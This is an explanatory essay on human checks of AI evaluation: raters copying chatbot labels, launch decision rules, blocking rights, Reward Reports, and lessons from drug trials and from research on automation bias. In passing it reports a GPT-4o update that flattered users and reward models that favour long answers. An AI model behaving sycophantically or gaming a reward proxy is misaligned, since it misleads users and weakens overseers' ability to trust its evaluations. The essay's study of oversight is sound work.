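|---|---|---|
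| Simulator's apparent error | 9 points | 6.75 points |
| Corrected estimate | 63% | 65% |
| Margin of error | 4.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Simulator's apparent worth | 185 extra people | about 350 extra people |

The estimate gets worse while its margin of error shrinks, and the simulator appears equivalent to almost twice as many people. If all 400 answers were copies, the correction would be zero and the company would report 72 percent with great confidence. The effect would be weaker if the raters used a different model that makes different mistakes, but many models share weaknesses.

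An AI judge would benefit in the same way, since it would be more likely to match the other raters if one of them had copied from a similar model. Omar and colleagues state that their test can't detect errors that the judge and the people share. When they simulated judges and raters with a shared bias towards certain labels, the test still rejected nearly all the judges that were less accurate than the people. This result is somewhat reassuring about raters who have picked up a chatbot's tastes, but copying would tie a rater's labels to the model's much more closely than the simulated bias did.

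Some AI help is harmless or even useful. A rater who uses a chatbot to find the source for a historical date may label the answer more accurately, as long as the rater reads the source. Help becomes a problem when the model suggests the verdict. Some companies show raters the model's label and ask them to correct it. This saves time when producing training data, but a tired rater will accept most of the suggestions, so the labels aren't independent enough for a validation sample. People whose judgments serve as a check should give them before seeing the model's.

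It is hard to prove that a rater copied a label from a model. A company can include a few items that people find easy and its models are known to get wrong. A rater who repeats the models' mistakes on several of these items is probably using a model, although a few honest raters will make the same mistakes. The company can also have a small group of raters work in a supervised room without access to AI, then compare their labels with those from the usual workforce. If the usual workforce agrees with the AI judge much more often than the supervised group does, copying probably explains some of the judge's good results. The company can also ask customers about their own conversations, as Bing asked searchers about their own searches, because customers have less reason than raters to let a model answer for them.

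## Decision rules that give human judgment force

In the satisfaction survey, 400 real answers lowered the estimate from 72 to 63 percent. Suppose the chatbot company requires 65 percent satisfaction to launch a new version. With a margin of error of 4 points, the true figure could be anywhere from 59 to 67. The company will launch if its rule is to do so unless the answers show that satisfaction is below 65 percent, but it will wait if its rule is to launch only when they show that satisfaction is above 65. A manager who can pick the rule after seeing the result will probably launch.

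A human check affects a decision only if some possible result would change it and somebody has the authority to make the change. Otherwise the company pays for 400 answers and then does what it had already planned. Companies can give people this authority through blocking rights, separate ownership of measures and checks, direct contact with users, written definitions of scores, and expiry dates.

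There seems to be no published study of whether any of these rules leads to better launches at an AI company. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let qualitative concerns block a launch, but outsiders can't tell whether one ever has. Microsoft's weekly relabeling for Bing shows that regular revalidation is practical, but it doesn't show what would have gone wrong without it. The rest of the case for these rules relies on analogy, mostly with drug regulation, hiring and clinical diagnosis.

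### Stopping a launch without a number

A blocking right lets named people hold a release because of a concern they can describe but not measure. The hold can be temporary. In the earlier example, permanently blocking all eight updates that made testers uneasy would have meant losing six good ones. Holding each for a week would have added eight weeks of delay in total, during which the team could have looked for whatever the testers had noticed.

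If the release goes ahead automatically when the week ends and nobody has found anything, the product team can just wait. Requiring a named executive to overrule the testers in writing makes someone responsible for ignoring them. This changes the incentives in the launch meeting, where approving a version with a good win rate used to be the safest choice.

People can abuse the right to place a hold, since a research team that wants more time could object to almost anything. The company should record each hold, the reason for it and what happened afterwards. After 20 or 30 holds, it would have some idea of how often the testers' unease predicts a real fault.

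### Who runs the check

A product manager whose bonus depends on customer satisfaction shouldn't run the survey that measures it, even if the manager is honest. If true satisfaction is 63 percent and the team surveys five random samples of 400 customers because it keeps finding ways to improve the method, the best of the five estimates will average about 65.4 percent, just above the launch threshold. The team can then report a real survey result that makes an inadequate version appear ready to launch.

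An owner outside the product team would choose the sample for each check of the preference model, fix the questions in advance and report every result to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. The owner also needs a separate budget, or the product team could cancel a check it expected to fail. People who don't work on the model know less about its weaknesses, so the engineers who do should be able to suggest cases to test, as long as they don't decide which results count.

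When OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, the same team made and scored the forecasts. The team had publicly registered both the forecasts and the scoring rules, which partly substituted for separate ownership because it left the team less freedom to pick the favorable results.

### Reading conversations and meeting users

An executive could spend an hour before each launch reading 30 randomly chosen conversations with the new version. If 10 percent of conversations contain a curt answer, the executive has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one. The chance falls to 26 percent for a fault that affects 1 percent of conversations, and to about 2 percent for one that affects 0.07 percent. Reading a random sample is therefore a good way to notice common problems of tone, which metrics often miss, but to find rare harm the executive also needs to read conversations that users or graders have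 flagged.

The conversations that executives read have to be selected at random because a product team would choose its best examples. But one upsetting conversation can influence an executive more than statistics from a million ordinary ones. Meeting users can reveal what a transcript leaves out, such as why a customer stopped asking questions, but people who agree to a meeting are rarely typical.

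Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts before a release, and OpenAI's testers talk to each candidate model. Public accounts don't show whether the people who make the final decision do either.

### Writing down what a score stands for

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that a company would keep updating as long as it uses a system that learns from feedback. Its six parts cover who runs the system, what it optimizes and why, whom it affects, how it works, how the company tests it, and how the company will maintain it.

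The report distinguishes performance metrics, which designers optimize, from oversight metrics, which they monitor but don't include in the reward. The chatbot company might train on an AI judge's verdicts and separately monitor complaints from customers who write in a second language. The designers have to explain why they left each oversight metric out of the reward. One good reason is that training on the complaints would make them less useful as a warning.

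The report also sets a date for its next review and lists events that would bring the review forward, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a group with audit rights demanding an audit. A changelog records what the designers changed and what they learned. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between the report and other documentation, which usually describes a model at one moment.

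The designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, helped produce an example report. Its questions include which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. A list of test results doesn't answer either question. The example shows that designers can complete such a report, but not that doing so improves their decisions.

The leading AI companies don't appear to publish Reward Reports. They publish long safety reports with each major model, and OpenAI has its Model Spec, but neither necessarily explains who can stop a release.

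For a single score, a company could put the essentials on one page:

| Entry | Example for the chatbot company |
|---|---|
| Name | AI-judge win rate against the previous version |
| Stands for | Which of two answers customers would prefer |
| Which customers | Those asking single questions in English |
| Not tested on | Long conversations; customers writing in a second language |
| Owner of the score | Chatbot team |
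| Owner of the check | User research |
| Who can hold a launch | Head of user research or any two expert testers |
| Expires | After six months, or sooner if the judge, its instructions or the chatbot's base model changes |

The last row gives the score an expiry date, so that the company doesn't go on using an old score by default until someone proves it wrong. Anyone who wants to keep using the score after that date must first pay for new human judgments. Six months is an arbitrary choice, and a chatbot can change a great deal in that time, so the page also lists events that end the score's validity early.

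### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

Medicine has decades of experience with decisions based on proxies. A *surrogate endpoint* is an interim measure, such as a laboratory test or scan, that researchers use in place of how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. It lets them finish a trial sooner and with fewer patients.

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987.

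According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The researchers then randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate endpoint in everyone in the comparison.

*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, over an average of ten months.

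| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. The researchers stopped giving both in April 1989. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they also stopped that part early because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

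The extra heartbeats predicted death, so they were a good proxy for identifying patients at risk. But suppressing them with these drugs didn't remove the risk. A reward model that favors long answers can fail in the same way, since making an answer longer doesn't make it more careful.

Individual doctors would have struggled to notice the harm. A doctor with 20 such patients could expect between one and two deaths in ten months with the drugs and fewer than one without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so doctors had no warning from those either. The researchers found the harm by withholding an apparently successful drug from half the patients and counting deaths. A chatbot company can run the same kind of comparison, but it first has to decide what counts as leaving a user worse off.

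### Approval first, proof later

In 1992, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced *accelerated approval*. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to verify the benefit. An AI company would do something similar if it launched a chatbot because an AI judge rated it highly and promised to ask users later.

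Companies have often been late in completing confirmatory trials. By the end of 2021, the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, and 104 of them had incomplete confirmatory trials, according to the HHS inspector general's report *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Thirty-five of those 104 had a trial past its original completion date, including four with trials between five and nearly 12 years late. Another study, summarized by HCPLive, found that 54 of 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 had missed their deadlines.

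More recent delays look shorter. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found that 24 trial requirements were overdue in January 2026, seven of them by more than a year. The studies count delays differently, so this isn't firm evidence of improvement.

In *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research counted 344 accelerated approvals by the end of 2024. Of these, 189 had become full approvals, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were unresolved. About one in five of the resolved cases therefore ended in withdrawal.

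Full approval doesn't always prove a benefit that patients would notice. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogate endpoints again at the confirmatory stage. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials that led to full approval of cancer drugs showed a significant effect on survival. Some of the other drugs may still help, because a trial can miss a small effect and patients in the comparison group sometimes switch to the new drug. But confirming one proxy with another is a weak check, as it is when a company uses an AI judge to validate its reward model.

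Waiting for proof would also have shortened lives. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 older Americans received cancer drugs early through this route from 2012 to 2020 and gained roughly 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of that gain. Only 45 percent of the patients received a drug for a use shown to extend life, and 17 percent received one for a use that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew. This is a reasonable argument for provisional approval, provided that someone finishes testing whether the drugs work.

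The manufacturer has little reason to hurry, because it can sell the drug while the trial continues. Recruitment also becomes harder once patients can get the drug without joining a trial. Congress responded in its spending law for 2023 by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval. *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance from the FDA, explains this power. According to RAPS, companies must now report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if they don't conduct the trial diligently.

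An AI company could copy these rules fairly easily. It could start asking users before the full launch, keep a randomly chosen group on the old version until it has the answers, and agree in advance who will reverse the launch if the answers are bad. If it gives everyone the new version first, it will have no comparison group.

Even a timely objection does nothing if the decision-maker can ignore it. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisory panel had voted against it, and some members resigned. One of them told *The Washington Post* that he didn't want to take part in a "sham process", according to AJMC (2025). The manufacturer withdrew the drug in January 2024, after Medicare had limited its coverage. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identifies three accelerated approvals, in a sample of 24, that the FDA granted despite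 concerns from its reviewers or advisers. Two of those three drugs are now off the market. Nobody has counted how often the FDA was right to overrule such concerns, so these cases don't show that advisers should have a veto.

### When people should not overrule the model

Giving people more power over a model is worthwhile only if their objections are usually good, and a large body of research suggests they are not. Psychologists have long compared *clinical prediction*, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case, with *mechanical prediction*, in which a formula combines them. Grove, Zald and colleagues analyzed 136 of these comparisons in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only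 6 to 16 percent. This pattern held regardless of how experienced the experts were.

Overruling a model can make decisions worse. If a model is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no cases, an expert is right in 70 percent, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 38 cases out of 100. The model is right in 24 of those and the expert in 14, so an expert who overrules the model at every disagreement adds ten mistakes. The expert can improve the result only by knowing which disagreements to act on.

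*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers were free to ignore it. Retention mattered to the firms because half of workers left within 99 days and new workers spent their first weeks in paid training. People hired with the test in place stayed substantially longer than those hired before the firms introduced it.

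Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who more often hired applicants with lower test ratings over those with higher ones ended up with workers who left sooner. If these managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, their workers should have stayed longer. The study wasn't an experiment, and the researchers had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because a higher-rated applicant turned the job down.

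People may also reject a model for bad reasons. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid relying on algorithms even when they predict better than people. *Human aversion?* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people punish an algorithm's mistakes more than the same mistakes by a person. Some people show the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, but *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject. Expert testers with a blocking right might therefore be especially likely to reject a good preference model.

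These findings apply best when the target is stable and someone later checks the outcome. Neither the test nor the manager decides, for example, whether a worker stays for six months. For the same reason, a chatbot company that wants to know which customers will cancel should usually trust a well-tested model over its sales staff. One exception comes from an American court, where *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that a risk score didn't make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judges with the score would have made the decisions worse.

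The findings don't apply when the human judgment is itself what the company wants to measure. If it wants to know whether customers find an answer curt, and most of them do, a model that predicted otherwise is wrong, however accurate it has been in the past.

Expert testers are a harder case because they aren't the customers. When they predict that users will dislike an update, the research gives good reason to prefer data. But a tester who thinks an update flatters people is judging whether it meets the company's own standard, and counting happy users can't show whether it does. Testers' doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025 therefore deserved little weight as a forecast of users' approval, which the A/B test had measured directly, but much more as a judgment of how the model was treating people.

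The comparison with clinical formulas is weaker still because training against a reward model changes a chatbot's answers so that they score well, whereas a formula for diagnosing patients doesn't change the patients.

### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Governments often respond to doubts about algorithms by requiring a person to review the output. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy.

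Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human reviewer looks like a safeguard. Requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve this, since reviewers who can override an algorithm still have trouble telling when it is wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed human review works, before the public approves the plan.

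Experiments support the concern about people's abilities. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. In one task, detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

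People and AI together can also do better than either alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. MIT Sloan reports that combinations are most promising where people alone outperform the AI, presumably because they can better recognize its mistakes.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with an automated aid followed its wrong advice and missed problems it hadn't pointed out. The missed problems are a particular concern for a company whose staff check only the answers its models flag.

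Jemielniak also discusses the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*, in which a reviewer has the formal authority to override a system but lacks the information, time or support to use it, and then takes the blame when something goes wrong. The article makes an argument rather than reporting a new study, but this situation would be easy to create. A reviewer who has to approve 500 answers in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each.

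Automation bias and algorithm aversion are compatible, because people who don't know when a model is likely to be wrong can both accept its bad advice and reject its good advice. Making them more trusting or more suspicious therefore won't make them better reviewers.

### Telling a working check from a signature

A high approval rate doesn't prove a reviewer is careless. If 99 percent of answers are acceptable, a careful reviewer and one who reads nothing will both approve almost all of them. The company can tell them apart by slipping in 20 answers it knows are bad. The careful reviewer might reject 16, while the other will reject none.

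The experiments and the medical cases suggest what else to look for:

- The reviewer judges the answer before seeing the model's verdict, which leaves less room for automation bias.
- The reviewer sees some cases that no model has flagged.
- An objection holds the release until someone with authority answers it, so that the company can't treat it as mere advice.
- The reviewer's pay and position don't depend on the launch.
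- Somebody later finds out who was right and tells the reviewer, who otherwise has no way to learn which disagreements to act on.

An outsider with access to the records could verify all of these. No AI company appears to have published an experiment that compares launches with and without them.

Planting known faults works well for answers, because a reviewer sees hundreds of them, but a company makes too few launches to plant 20 bad ones. It could instead put an old mistake through its current process. For example, OpenAI could give its testers the withdrawn version of GPT-4o under a new name, among several real candidates. The company's sycophancy test would probably catch that version now, so OpenAI would have to hide that score from the people deciding on the launch. It could then see whether those people would stop a release with good metrics because the testers thought something was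 off.
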